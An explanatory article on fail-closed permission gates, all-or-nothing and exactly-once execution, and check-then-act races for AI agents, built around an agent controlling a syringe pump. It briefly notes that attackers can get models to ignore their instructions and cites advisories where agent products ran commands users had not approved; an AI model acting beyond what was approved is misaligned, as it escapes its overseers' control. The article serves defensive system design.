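# Fail-closed, all-or-nothing action: how systems refuse by default and avoid partial effects

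## What it means to fail closed and to act atomically

A computer system fails closed when it refuses any action that it cannot confirm is permitted by its rules, even when the part that does the checking has broken down. It acts atomically when every action either takes effect completely or leaves no effect. The first idea comes from computer security and the second largely from databases, but a program that accepts requests to move money, change records or drive machines needs both. Such programs now receive requests from AI agents, systems in which a language model proposes the next step and a surrounding program, the harness, carries it out.

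Actuation is carrying out a request that changes something outside the program that sent it. The effect is that change, and the gate is the component that receives the request and decides whether it may take effect. The hard cases arise when the gate cannot decide or when an effect stops partway.

### A request for 50 ml

An AI agent controlling a laboratory syringe pump might send a request to dispense 50 ml of a reagent into vessel 7 and record the amount against batch 112. The request goes through parsing, a permission check, execution, confirmation and recording, and it can go wrong at any stage.

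Parsing turns the message into a command. If the message contains the number 50 and no unit, a lenient parser fills in a default, which may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. According to KD Scientific's manual for its KDS100 syringe pump, the operator enters the diameter of the syringe and the pump sets its units of volume from that, so a bare "50" could mean a different volume when somebody fits a different syringe.

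Next the gate checks whether this agent may use this reagent, vessel and batch. The server that holds the rules may be down, or it may return an answer that was correct a minute ago, before a chemist closed the batch.

During execution, the plunger can stall, the syringe can run dry, or the power can fail when 20 ml have gone into the vessel. Even if the pump succeeds, the network may lose its confirmation, and the agent can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. At the recording step, the database may reject the entry when the liquid is already in the vessel, or accept an entry of 50 ml for a vessel that contains 20 ml.

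Real pumps differ in how they handle the power cut at 20 ml. The KDS100 has a dispensing mode that counts the volume and stops at the target, and the operator can program the pump either to resume after an interruption or to stay stopped. According to Next Advance's *syringe pump SP1000 series manual*, the start button pauses and resumes a run, and the operator switches the power off to start the program over. If an unplanned power cut has the same effect as the switch, pressing the button again would add another 50 ml to the 20. So the vessel may end up with 50 ml, 20 ml or 70 ml, depending on the pump and a setting that the agent may not know about. It can end up with 50 ml only if the pump's count of the volume already dispensed survives the cut.

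### Closed, open, safe and operational

If the permission server does not respond, a fail-closed gate refuses the 50 ml, while a fail-open gate lets the pump run even though the check never finished. A fail-operational design keeps working through the fault, for example by querying a second server with the same rules, so the gate still gets a real decision.

Programmers can easily overlook the choice between refusing and allowing a request because it sits in an error handler. A US defence guideline published by STIG Viewer (2023) recommends that failures follow the same code path as refusals, so functions like isAuthorized() and validate() should return false when they fail. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between AI agents and their tools, makes the rule more explicit. A request moves from "proposed" to "evaluating" and then to "permitted", "deferred" or "denied". If any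 failure prevents the system from producing a valid record of its decision, the request counts as denied. The system re-evaluates a deferred request, such as one awaiting human approval, when the approval arrives.

"Fail-safe" has two conflicting meanings, which *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes as opposing design alternatives. In one, it is a synonym for "fail-secure" and means that a system keeps its secure state when it fails, though the failure may damage something. In the other, the failing system protects data, property and life, though an intruder may benefit. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses *fail safe* for the protection against damage and *fail secure* for the protection of the secure state. NIST's usage is better, so "fail-safe" without qualification has NIST's sense from here on.

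*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets people inside leave in an emergency. A lock that jammed the door shut during a fire would be fail-secure but unsafe.

The term "fail-closed" can also cause confusion when applied to machines, because plant engineers use it for a valve that a spring pushes shut when the power or air supply fails. A fail-closed gate only has to block a request, which leaves the equipment as it was. In the formal definition in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026), a refusal returns the state unchanged. If vessel 7 is filling through an open inlet and the agent's credential expired a minute before it sent the command to shut the inlet, the gate will correctly refuse the command under its own rules, and the vessel will overflow.

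A refusal therefore leaves the equipment in whatever condition it was in, good or bad. The safe state, where a machine should end up when it stops acting, is a separate choice. The US federal security control in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* requires a system to fail to a known state, but each organisation must specify that state and the failures that should lead to it.

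### Why the default is refusal

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles. One of them is fail-safe defaults: a system should start from no access and grant it only under identified conditions. They credited this idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. (What they call "safe", Shirey calls "secure".) The principle was still being taught forty-two years later, when Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed the original journal page to a university security class.

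Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument for refusing by default is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the laboratory keeps a list of vessels that the agent may fill, and somebody forgets vessel 7. The next request for vessel 7 fails, a chemist complains, and somebody corrects the list that afternoon. If the laboratory instead lists the vessels that the agent must not fill, and somebody forgets the waste bottle with the incompatible solvent, every ordinary request still succeeds. The gap stays open until a request for the waste bottle arrives, and people may discover it only through an accident, if at all. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought, and the default is the only rule that covers those objects.

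The argument assumes that someone sees the refusal and reports it. A human user who cannot access a file usually complains, but an agent may just try another tool, and the mistake in the list can then stay hidden for a while. A laboratory that relies on this argument should therefore send the refusals to a person.

For AI agents, refusal by default has to be enforced outside the language model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They rank refusal by default at the point where the agent calls a tool as the most critical design pattern for agent security, because a user or an attacker can get a model to ignore its written instructions. *Never the Number* (2026) states as an invariant that a component that can fabricate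 may influence what the system proposes but not what it executes. The paper concludes that the gate must refuse an unsupported request outright rather than substitute a similar one. If the pump cannot deliver 50 ml at the requested rate, for example, the gate has failed if the pump delivers it at some other rate.

Refusal by default protects only the paths where the system runs a check. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore paired it with complete mediation, the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then.

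Most laboratories would fail this test simply because their equipment accepts commands in more than one way. A pump has buttons on the front, and Next Advance's *syringe pump SP2200 manual* has a section on configuring a serial network of pumps. A gate that checks only the agent's requests to a web interface would miss commands sent over the serial cable. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes the same problem on a user's computer, where one agent clicks through the screen, another calls a programming interface and a third issues a tool call, and all of them can reach the same files, calendars and payments. It proposes checking each action just before it leaves the agent and affects the environment, whichever channel the agent uses.

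### All or nothing

A gate can refuse every action it should and still leave 20 ml in a vessel if an action it permits stops partway. This is a failure of atomicity, which the permission rules do not address.

Gray (1981) took the idea of atomic action from contract law, where either all parties are bound or none are, and wrote that a transaction "either happens or it does not". In *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) call a sequence of steps all-or-nothing if, from the standpoint of whoever requested it, it always either completes or backs out so thoroughly that it seems never to have started. Anything in between is a partial effect. *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* gives the example of two accounts that hold $10 and $15. A program moves $5 from the first to the second by writing the new balances one after the other. If the machine crashes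 between the writes, the accounts hold $5 and $15, and $5 is lost.

The word "atomic" has a second meaning. Saltzer and Kaashoek note that database designers use it mainly for all-or-nothing, while hardware designers use it for before-or-after, which means that two simultaneous actions have the same result as if one had finished before the other began. Suppose vessel 7 has room for 80 ml and two agents each want to add 50 ml. Both check, both find enough room, and both dispense, so 20 ml end up on the bench. All-or-nothing atomicity, the kind that matters for the power cut, would not have prevented this spill, because each action was completed.

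Saltzer and Kaashoek build an all-or-nothing action out of steps that can fail by picking one step as the commit point. Before that point, the action must be able to back out at any instant without leaving a trace, and afterward it must run to the end whatever happens. Everything that might fail therefore belongs before the commit point. For the pump, this means checking permission, making sure that the syringe holds 50 ml and the vessel has room for it, and reserving a place in the batch record. Anything visible from outside must wait until after the commit. Saltzer and Kaashoek's examples include printing a cheque and drilling a hole. Squirting reagent into a vessel is the same sort of act, so the pump has to commit before the plunger moves.

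The plunger then has to finish its stroke, and no pump is guaranteed to do so. Programs that edit files avoid this problem by making all changes in a working copy, then swapping it for the original in a single step. Saltzer and Kaashoek's golden rule is never to modify the only copy. The pump can't follow that rule with vessel 7, because there is no other copy of the vessel.

What remains is to finish late. Saltzer and Kaashoek allow an action to complete after a crash, through a clean-up procedure, provided that nobody who uses the result can look at it in the meantime. A pump that resumes at 20 ml and delivers the other 30 comes close to this, if the count survived and if the chemistry tolerates an hour's pause. (Some effects tolerate nothing of the kind. A mixture that has already reacted is irreversible, and so is a sent email.)

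But here atomicity conflicts with complete mediation. Suppose a chemist cancels batch 112 while the power is off. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle explicitly covers recovery, so the remaining 30 ml need a new permission check, which will fail. The gate then blocks the rest, leaving the 20 ml already dispensed as a permanent partial effect. If the pump resumes without a check, it completes an action that nobody now permits. No pump setting removes this conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and either choice could be right for a given reagent.

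### Three promises

The buyer of a pump interface probably wants three guarantees: it does nothing unauthorised, it never carries out only part of a request, and it never carries out the same request twice. These guarantees are separate, though they are easy to confuse because all three hold when nothing goes wrong. A pump with flawless permission rules can still stop at 20 ml when asked for 50 ml. A pump that always delivers either exactly 50 ml or nothing can still do so for someone without authorisation. If the pump delivers an authorised 50 ml, the confirmation is lost, and the agent sends the request again, the vessel ends up holding 100 ml even though each delivery was authorised and complete. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise the second request as a repeat.

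All three promises are negative, which makes them hard to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that showing that a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Some kinds of evidence come closer to this than others.

A proof can establish the most. It can cover every order of crashes and lost messages in a model, for any of the three promises, and can also show that no design keeps a promise under certain conditions. But the model may leave out real failures, such as a stalled plunger. A reliability calculation estimates how often a protective device will fail when needed, rather than showing that it never will. This works better for worn parts than for forged requests. Studies of source code can show how often programmers write lenient parsers and careless error handlers, which bears mainly on the first promise, but they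 don't measure how often those flaws cause accidents.

Prototypes can show that a mechanism for holding back or undoing effects works, and how much delay it adds, but only on the tasks their builders chose. In fault-injection experiments, researchers deliberately cause a failure, such as cutting the power at 20 ml or dropping the confirmation, and observe what the agent does next. This is the most direct way to catch partial and duplicate actions, though a clean result covers only the faults that someone thought to inject. Accident reports establish that a failure nobody anticipated occurred in a working installation, and they often include the sequence of events. They are little help in estimating how often such failures occur, because people don't file reports when a pump restarts correctly.

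This evidence means little without a measure of what the gate lets through, because an unplugged pump would also satisfy all three promises. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports safety separately from the share of legitimate actions allowed, because a restrictive policy could lower the success rate of attacks in its experiments by declining more actions. Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as a security violation when an intruder stops an authorised user from reading or changing information. A gate that loses contact with its permission server can block the chemist in the same way without an intruder, and outage reports show how long this lasts.

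## Proofs: when an action can be guaranteed to happen exactly once

To put 50 ml into vessel 7 exactly once, the pump must run at least once and at most once. Each condition is easy to meet on its own. An agent that resends its request until it gets an answer will eventually fill the vessel, and an agent that never resends will not ask for a second dose. Proofs about crashes and lost messages show when a designer can guarantee both conditions. Most of the requirements apply to the receiver of the request, which the agent doesn't control.

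### Actions that nothing can undo

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions of a computer system into three classes. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no recovery after a crash. A protected action, such as changing a balance in a database, is one the system must be able to undo or redo. A real action cannot be undone once it has happened. Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings, and the stroke of a syringe pump is also a real action. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, describes real actions as those involving sensors, actuators and messages to the outside, and suggests that the remedy for a fired missile might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

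Protected actions depend on a log kept in storage that survives a crash. Before a database changes a record, it writes the old and new values to this log. Lindsay explains that one more write, a commit record at the end of the log, makes the whole transaction final. After a crash, a recovery program looks for the commit record. If the program finds it, it redoes any changes that had not reached the disk. Otherwise, it restores the old values.

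Restoring old values can't undo a real action, so Gray postponed it. During the transaction the system only records what it is going to do, and it acts only after the commit record is safely in the log. For the pump, this gives the order that Saltzer and Kaashoek's commit point requires, and it adds a log entry, "dispense 50 ml into vessel 7", that a recovery program can use. If any check fails before the commit, the system discards the list of postponed actions and the vessel stays empty.

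A crash can also interrupt the system while it works through that list. On restart it begins the list again, so it needs a way to avoid repeating what it has already done. Gray gave every postponed action a name, such as a sequence number, so that duplicates could be recognised and dropped. This works well for a page of data on a disk because the page, unlike a vessel of liquid, can carry its own version number, and a single write changes both the data and the number. A recovery program that finds the new number leaves the page alone.

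### Between the stroke and the record

The pump's controller therefore has to record the stroke somewhere else, either before or after the plunger moves. If it writes "done" and crashes before the stroke, the record shows 50 ml but the vessel is empty, and the recovery program does nothing. Brave New Geek's *You Cannot Have Exactly-Once Delivery* describes the same loss in messaging systems, where a receiver that acknowledges a message and crashes before processing it permanently loses the work. If the controller instead writes "done" after the stroke, a crash in between leaves a full vessel and no record, so the recovery program dispenses another 50 ml.

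Faster storage shortens this crash window but can't eliminate it. Logging "about to dispense" beforehand, as Gray's method does, can't eliminate it either. That entry identifies the request in doubt, but the log is the same whether or not the plunger moved. A recovery program that reads only the log must therefore do the same thing in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

*Implementing Recoverable Requests Using Queues* (Bernstein, Hsu and Mann, 1990) describes a design in which a server takes a request from a queue, carries it out in a database and puts a reply in another queue, all in one transaction. A crash partway through undoes all of this and returns the request to the queue, so the server processes every request exactly once. A client program must then act on the reply, perhaps by printing a ticket or dispensing cash, and in general this step is guaranteed only to happen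 "at least once". The client can avoid repeating the action if the output device is what the paper calls testable, meaning that a program can read its state, such as the number of the next ticket in a printer.

A testable printer restores the stronger guarantee. Before the client collects the reply, it reads the printer's next ticket number, and the queue stores that number in the same operation that hands over the reply. If the client crashes, it reads the printer's number again when it restarts. If the number has changed, the ticket has already been printed; otherwise, it still needs printing. The University of Washington lecture slide *Non-Undoable Operations* requires this testability for any operation that a system can neither undo nor safely repeat. A companion slide, *Optimizations*, recommends making repeats harmless where possible, for example by labelling a receipt with the request's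 serial number.

A pump would be testable if it kept a running total of the volume dispensed and the total survived a power cut. Suppose the total is 1,240 ml before a request for 50 ml. After a crash, a total of 1,240 means nothing happened, 1,290 means the stroke finished, and 1,260 means the pump stopped after 20 ml. Bernstein and colleagues assume that the device either acted or didn't, so their argument doesn't cover this last case. A fine enough counter does cover it, because it shows that 30 ml still have to be dispensed.

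The comparison also assumes that nobody else used the pump between the two readings, and that the counter measures liquid. Many counters would instead measure how far the plunger moves, so if the tube leaked, the total could rise by 50 while the vessel gained 35. A scale under the vessel is better evidence. For devices that a program cannot read, Bernstein and colleagues suggest asking a person to find out what happened, or accepting that some actions will be lost.

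### The two generals

Even if neither machine crashes, a lost message can leave the agent and the pump without confirmation of each other's state. The standard proof uses a puzzle about two generals, which Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, trace to a 1978 work by Gray. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills. They will win only if they attack together, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and if no message gets through, neither attacks.

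Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the core of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some protocol gets both generals to attack, and pick the one that needs the fewest delivered messages.
2. The enemy may capture the messenger who carries the last message. Its sender expects no reply and cannot tell, so the sender attacks either way.
3. The receiver must then attack even without the message, or the protocol would sometimes send one general into the valley alone.
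4. The protocol therefore works without its last message, which contradicts the choice of the shortest one.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of what each general knows. When the first messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the second knows. If the second sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, the first learns this, but the second doesn't know that it arrived. Each delivered message adds one more level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but a coordinated attack needs every level at once, which is called common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that a correct protocol guarantees that neither general ever attacks. The University of Washington notes add that the problem arises even when every messenger gets through, because any of them could have been captured.

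The theorem rules out a batch record that changes at the same moment as the vessel, with both sides certain of it, but allows a record that is updated later. Halpern and Moses show that weaker goals, such as both sides acting eventually, are attainable in many practical systems. University of Washington's *Two-phase commit* similarly argues that databases should aim to make several changes at one logical instant rather than one physical instant. An hour's delay in updating the batch record does no harm if nobody can read it while it is out of date.

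### Prepare, vote, commit

Two-phase commit is the classic way to achieve this. Suppose two databases must change together, with a stock ledger subtracting 50 ml of reagent and a batch record adding 50 ml. A third program, the coordinator, runs the protocol.

In the first phase, the coordinator sends both databases a prepare request. Each database does all the work that could fail. The stock ledger checks that 50 ml are available, locks the entry so that no other transaction can change it, and saves the old and new values in its own log. Each database then votes yes or no. In the second phase, if both votes are yes, the coordinator writes a commit record to its log and instructs the databases to make their changes final. If either vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it instructs them to abort.

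Gray compares two-phase commit to a wedding, in which the minister asks each party in turn and pronounces them married only after both have said "I do". A database may abort for any reason until it votes yes. After that it can't abort on its own, even if it crashes, because it reads its vote from the log when it restarts.

The protocol can stall between the vote and the decision. Suppose the stock ledger votes yes and the coordinator then crashes. The ledger can't safely abort, because the coordinator may have written the commit record and instructed the other database to commit. It can't safely commit either, because the other database may have voted no. It can query the other database, which resolves the uncertainty if that database has received the decision or has not yet voted. But if the other database has also voted yes and received no decision, both must wait until the coordinator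 recovers. Meanwhile the lock stays in place, and every other request for that reagent has to wait. An operator can force a decision by hand, at the risk that the two records will disagree.

This is a form of failing closed, since a blocked database takes no action until it learns the decision. Engineers have tried to avoid the wait with three-phase commit, which adds a round of messages. As Brave New Geek's *Understanding Consensus* describes it, the coordinator tells all participants that it is going to commit, collects their acknowledgements, and only then tells them to commit. If the coordinator fails, the remaining participants can work out the decision from how far the protocol had got. But they first have to know that it has failed, and when messages can take any length of time, a failed machine can't be distinguished from a slow one, according to the University of Washington notes.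 If the network splits in two, the machines on each side may conclude that the other side has failed and reach opposite decisions.

### Why a pump cannot vote yes

A yes vote means the participant will be able to finish the action whatever happens next. A database can justify that vote because the new values are already in its log. To commit, it only has to copy them into place, and if a crash interrupts the copying, it can copy them again. Because disks can fail, Gray's design keeps the log on several devices that are unlikely to fail together, and adding another copy reduces the risk further.

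A pump can also prepare before it votes. It can check that the syringe holds 50 ml, reserve vessel 7, fill the tubing and arm the motor. These steps make a failure less likely, but the plunger may still jam at 20 ml, and a second attempt may not free it. A yes vote from the pump therefore means only that it will probably deliver the liquid, and a protocol that treats the vote as a guarantee will sometimes commit a record of liquid that never arrived.

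One such device can still take part if it goes last. The two databases prepare and vote, the pump runs, and the coordinator commits or aborts according to the result. This reverses Gray's order, in which the plunger waits for the commit, so the coordinator can still abort cleanly if the plunger jams before any liquid flows. If the plunger stops at 20 ml, neither committing nor aborting is right, and the records need a way to enter 20 ml. Both databases also stay locked during the stroke, and the crash window returns, because the coordinator may fail after the stroke and before writing its commit record. The pump therefore must be testable. The method works for only one such device, since two can't both go last.

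### When the first request may still arrive

An agent that calls a remote service must also consider that a request that has not yet taken effect may still do so later. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which introduces the LIMBO test environment for agents, distinguishes five possible states of a write request: the service may not have executed it, may have executed it once, may be about to execute it late, may have executed part of it, or may have executed it more than once. A timeout looks the same to the agent whether the request was lost, its confirmation was lost, or the request is still on its way.

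Li proves that no policy of checking before retrying can guarantee exactly-once action when requests may arrive late and the agent has no limit on how late. Under such a policy, the agent reads the scale and sends the request again if the vessel is empty.

The proof compares two worlds. In one, the network has lost the request, so it never runs. In the other, the request runs at time δ after the agent's timeout expires. Reads may also lag, so an effect shows up only after a further time λ. Suppose a policy relies only on what the agent can observe and, in the first world, always completes the task within some time T after the timeout. It must do this by resending the request. If δ is greater than T + λ, every reading through time T is the same in both worlds, so the policy also resends the request in the second world, where the original then runs as well.

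Suppose the agent sends the pump a request at 0 s, and the request gets stuck in a queue between them. The retry takes a different route.

| Time | What the agent sees | Vessel 7 if the request was lost | Vessel 7 if the request was delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Timeout | 0 ml | 0 ml |
| 35 s | Scale reads zero | 0 ml | 0 ml |
| 36 s | Retry succeeds | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| 90 s | Nothing, because it has stopped looking | 50 ml | 100 ml |

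Ignoring the duration of the stroke, T is 6 seconds and δ is 60, and the scale has no lag. The scale was accurate at 35 s and the agent read it correctly, but a correct reading of the present state doesn't show that an earlier request has finished. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by separating the authority of a query from its finality.

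Retrying less often only changes the odds. By the same argument, a policy that retries within T half the time when the request was lost also causes a duplicate half the time when the request was delayed for longer than T + λ. An agent that never retries causes no duplicates, but it leaves the vessel empty whenever the request was lost. It can then call a chemist, which is often the right choice, but the task remains unfinished until the chemist deals with it.

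Waiting works if the time a request can spend in transit has a known limit. If that limit is Δ, the agent waits for Δ + λ after the timeout and then reads the scale, and a zero is conclusive. Li notes that few services document such a limit. An agent that guesses one is exposed to any delay longer than its guess. One of Li's simulated faults draws the delay from a log-uniform distribution (each doubling of the delay is equally likely) between 40 seconds and two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. About 13% of these late requests would still be outstanding an hour after the agent sent them.

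The receiver can create the limit itself. If every request carried its send time and the pump discarded any command more than 60 seconds old, the original in the table could never have run at 90 s. The sender's and pump's clocks must agree fairly closely, and the pump must check the command's age after the last queue. Alternatively, the pump can offer a cancel command whose confirmation means that the original will never run. An agent can't supply this feature on its own because, as Zhu and colleagues observe, a local controller cannot promise to cancel a request that a remote service has already accepted unless the service offers a way to do so. They also treat the limit for a first request as separate from the limit for later attempts, so an agent that retries must wait out a new period of uncertainty.

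### Idempotency keys

Li's other proposition gives a condition under which retrying is safe. Suppose a service executes at most one request per idempotency key, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch from where it stopped. An agent that resends its request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement then gets exactly one execution in all five states. The delayed original, the retries and any copies made by the network all carry the same key, so at most one of them has an effect. The agent keeps resending until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one of them has an effect. This assumes the network and the service eventually work for long enough to answer.

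In the pump example, the retry at 36 s delivers 50 ml under key 7f3a. When the original request reaches the pump at 90 s with the same key, the pump finds the key in its table and does nothing. The agent never has to find out what happened to the original. Keys also cover the case where the network delivers one request twice. Checking misses this case because the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to read the scale.

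The agent's harness should generate the key and save it before sending the first request, because if it crashes and retries with a new key, the receiver will treat the retry as a new request. The receiver must look up the key, execute the request and store the result in a way that prevents two copies arriving together from both being treated as new. It should also reject a known key that arrives with different parameters, so that an agent can't accidentally reuse the key for 50 ml on a request for 80 ml. The simulated billing service in LIMBO does this, following the payment company Stripe.

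The harder condition is "at most once", which the receiver has to maintain through its own crashes. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* identifies the easier case, in which a request changes only the service's own database. The service can then save the key and make the change in one transaction, so a crash leaves both or neither. A pump can't include a physical stroke in a database transaction. If it saves the key before the stroke, a crash may leave the key saved but no dose delivered, and if it saves the key afterwards, a crash may cause a second dose. Moving this risk from the agent to the pump still helps, because the pump can read its own counter and the agent often can't. But the manufacturer has to build the recovery procedure, and the mention of a key in an interface manual doesn't show that it has.

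Keys can also expire. According to Knock's *Using One and Done to power idempotency*, the service stores a response for 24 hours and then treats the same key as a new request. That is long enough for a retry after a few seconds, but not for an agent that crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday. The action could also run twice if a retry succeeds and the delayed original request arrives after the key expires. The proof therefore holds only if every copy of the request arrives before the key expires, which again requires a limit on delays, though a much more generous one. Even so, in Li's experiments, offering keys on every write cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%.

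### Two irreversible effects

Keys control how many times one service acts, but they can't ensure that two services either both act or both refrain. Suppose two pumps from different manufacturers must each add a reagent to vessel 7, and either reagent alone ruins the batch. Whether the agent starts the pumps one at a time or together, it can't guarantee that both succeed or neither does. After one pump delivers its reagent, the other may still jam, run dry or reject the request, and the delivered reagent can't be removed. Resending the request to the failed pump helps only if that pump will eventually run.

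The same holds for any two independent services whose effects are irreversible and which make no promise in advance. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a runtime that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, states that software sitting above the tools cannot make such effects atomic across different services. The runtime holds back irreversible calls, such as emails and transfers, until the transaction commits. If it then releases two of them and the second keeps failing, it labels the result a partial commit and reports it to an operator.

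The services have to provide the remedy, by adding a step that binds the service but that the customer can still reverse. With a refundable hold on a flight, for example, the airline reserves the seat for the traveller, who can still give it up, while the agent looks for a hotel. The agent releases the seat if the hotel is full, and confirms both bookings if the hotel also offers a hold. This pattern, called Try-Confirm-Cancel, amounts to two-phase commit with the hold as the yes vote.

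Card payments use the same method when a merchant authorises a payment first and captures it later. On authorisation, the cardholder's bank sets the money aside, and the capture collects it. If the goods turn out to be out of stock, the merchant cancels the authorisation and no money moves. Escrow does the same for parties who don't trust each other, and Gray describes the escrow officer as the original model for the coordinator. In a house sale, the buyer gives the officer the money and the seller gives the officer the deed. The officer hands them over only after receiving both, and if one never arrives, returns the other.

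A hold differs from a vote in two-phase commit because it usually expires. Suppose the flight hold lasts 20 minutes and the hotel hold lasts a day. If the agent confirms the hotel and then crashes for an hour, the traveller ends up with a room and no flight. A database that had voted yes would have kept the seat locked for the whole hour, so nobody else could have booked it. The airline avoids this by letting the hold expire, which leaves the customer with some risk of a half-finished booking. An agent can reduce the risk by confirming the hold with the least time left first, and by not confirming anything unless all the holds will outlast a plausible outage.

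In Mohammadi and colleagues' travel example, an agent reserves a flight, hotel and car, then sends a confirmation email. The email has no hold and the agent can't recall it, so Atomix delays it until the reservations are settled. A single irreversible effect can always go last in this way, so an agent needs holds on every effect but one.

Liquids can also be held if each of the two pumps dispenses into its own measuring chamber above vessel 7, with a valve at the bottom. If a pump jams, a syringe runs empty or the power fails during the stroke, any reagent already dispensed is still in the chamber, and a chemist can drain it off. When both chambers hold the right amount, the coordinator opens both valves. A valve may stick, so the two pumps still can't give a perfect yes vote, but opening a valve is much easier to guarantee than a full syringe stroke.

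## Formal models of refusal: checking and acting in one step

A pump that never jams or runs twice can still overfill vessel 7 if the vessel's contents change after the gate checks it, as when two agents both found room for 50 ml. A person who bypasses the gate can also cause this. Suppose the gate permits 50 ml when the vessel has room for 80 ml, and a chemist pours in 60 ml by hand before the plunger moves. The pump then spills 30 ml because the gate's decision, though correct when made, is out of date.

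Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. It can also overdraw a bank account. An $80 payment from an account holding $100 passes the balance check, but if somebody withdraws $50 before the bank makes the payment, the account ends up $30 overdrawn.

AI agents widen the gap, because the language model usually spends a second or more deciding what to do after each check. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 multi-step agent tasks and found 56 in which a later step relies on something the agent read earlier and assumes to be unchanged. They fused such pairs of steps into single tools, which cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. A fused tool still runs the steps in sequence, so something can still change between them. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines the same failure within a single step of a browser agent, where the page changes after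 the agent picks a button but before the click lands. There is little other research on this problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review published in July, lists only two papers on it, one of them Lilienthal and Hong's.

### A decision and a next state

*Atomic Decision Boundaries*, published by Marcelo Fernandez in April 2026, models the gap formally. It describes the world by a state s, which holds everything that bears on permission, such as the volume in vessel 7 and the list of open batches. An action a is permissible only in some states. If the system carries out a in state s, the next state is T(s, a).

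An ordinary gate computes a decision from s, and some other component later applies T. Fernandez calls this a split system. In an atomic system, a single function F returns the decision and the next state together:

- If a is permissible in s, then F(s, a) = (allow, T(s, a)).
- If a is not permissible, then F(s, a) = (refuse, s).
- If the gate can't tell, F returns "escalate", leaves s as it was, and adds the request to a list that awaits a supervisor.

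In the second line, a refused request leaves the state unchanged, so nothing in the model can later depend on whether anyone made the request.

The notation alone doesn't guarantee that checking and acting happen in one step, since a gate that decides now and acts later also eventually produces a decision and a next state. Fernandez therefore requires F to be indivisible, so that nothing else can happen partway through.

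### The counterexample

The main theorem is that a split system can't guarantee that every action is permissible when it happens, if outside events can occur at any moment. One bad sequence is enough to prove this, and the chemist's pour supplies it:

| Step | What happens | Room left in vessel 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The gate checks the request for 50 ml and records "allow" | 80 ml |
| Outside event | The chemist pours in 60 ml | 20 ml |
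| Execute | The pump acts on the recorded decision | None, and 30 ml spill |

Better rules would not have helped, because the gate's rules gave the right result for the state it checked. A second check just before the stroke would not have helped either, because the chemist could still pour between that check and the stroke.

In an atomic system, the pump acts either before or after the chemist's pour. If it acts after, only 20 ml of room remains, so F refuses. If it acts before, its 50 ml fit and leave room for 30, and the chemist's 60 ml then overflow the vessel by the same 30 ml. The theorem doesn't rule out this overflow, because it guarantees only that the agent's own action was permissible when it took effect.

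A corollary covers human approval. Suppose the gate escalates the request at 9:00 and a supervisor approves it at 9:20. The pump will act on the vessel as it is at 9:20, which may have changed since the supervisor checked the screen. Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the system re-checks permissibility and applies the action in one step when it resolves the request. An approval should therefore authorize the action only if it is still permissible when it runs.

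*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the agent then did. In five of them, the approval remained valid after a relevant change. In OpenClaw, for example, a user's approval of a script still held after somebody rewrote the script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product ran something the user had not approved, such as the same command with different arguments. Re-checking the state would not catch those cases, so the gate must also compare the action with the exact one the user approved.

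### How much the theorem adds

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, studied Unix programs that run with an administrator's powers on behalf of an ordinary user. Such a program checks whether the user may read a file, then opens the file by name. An attacker who puts a different file under that name between the two steps can make the program open a file the user may not read. Dean and Hu proved that no sequence of separate checks prevents this if the attacker can win every race, because the attacker can swap the permitted file in before each check and the forbidden one back in afterwards. They noted that the argument applies wherever a program can't check something and acquire it in a single operation, and they called it a "folk theorem" because people already believed it.

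Dean and Hu's attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a single-processor machine and 117,573 times in a million on a machine with two processors. They proposed adding k more rounds of checking, so that an attacker would have to win at least 2k + 1 races. In a reply with the same main title, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues described an attack that beat this defence with very high probability.

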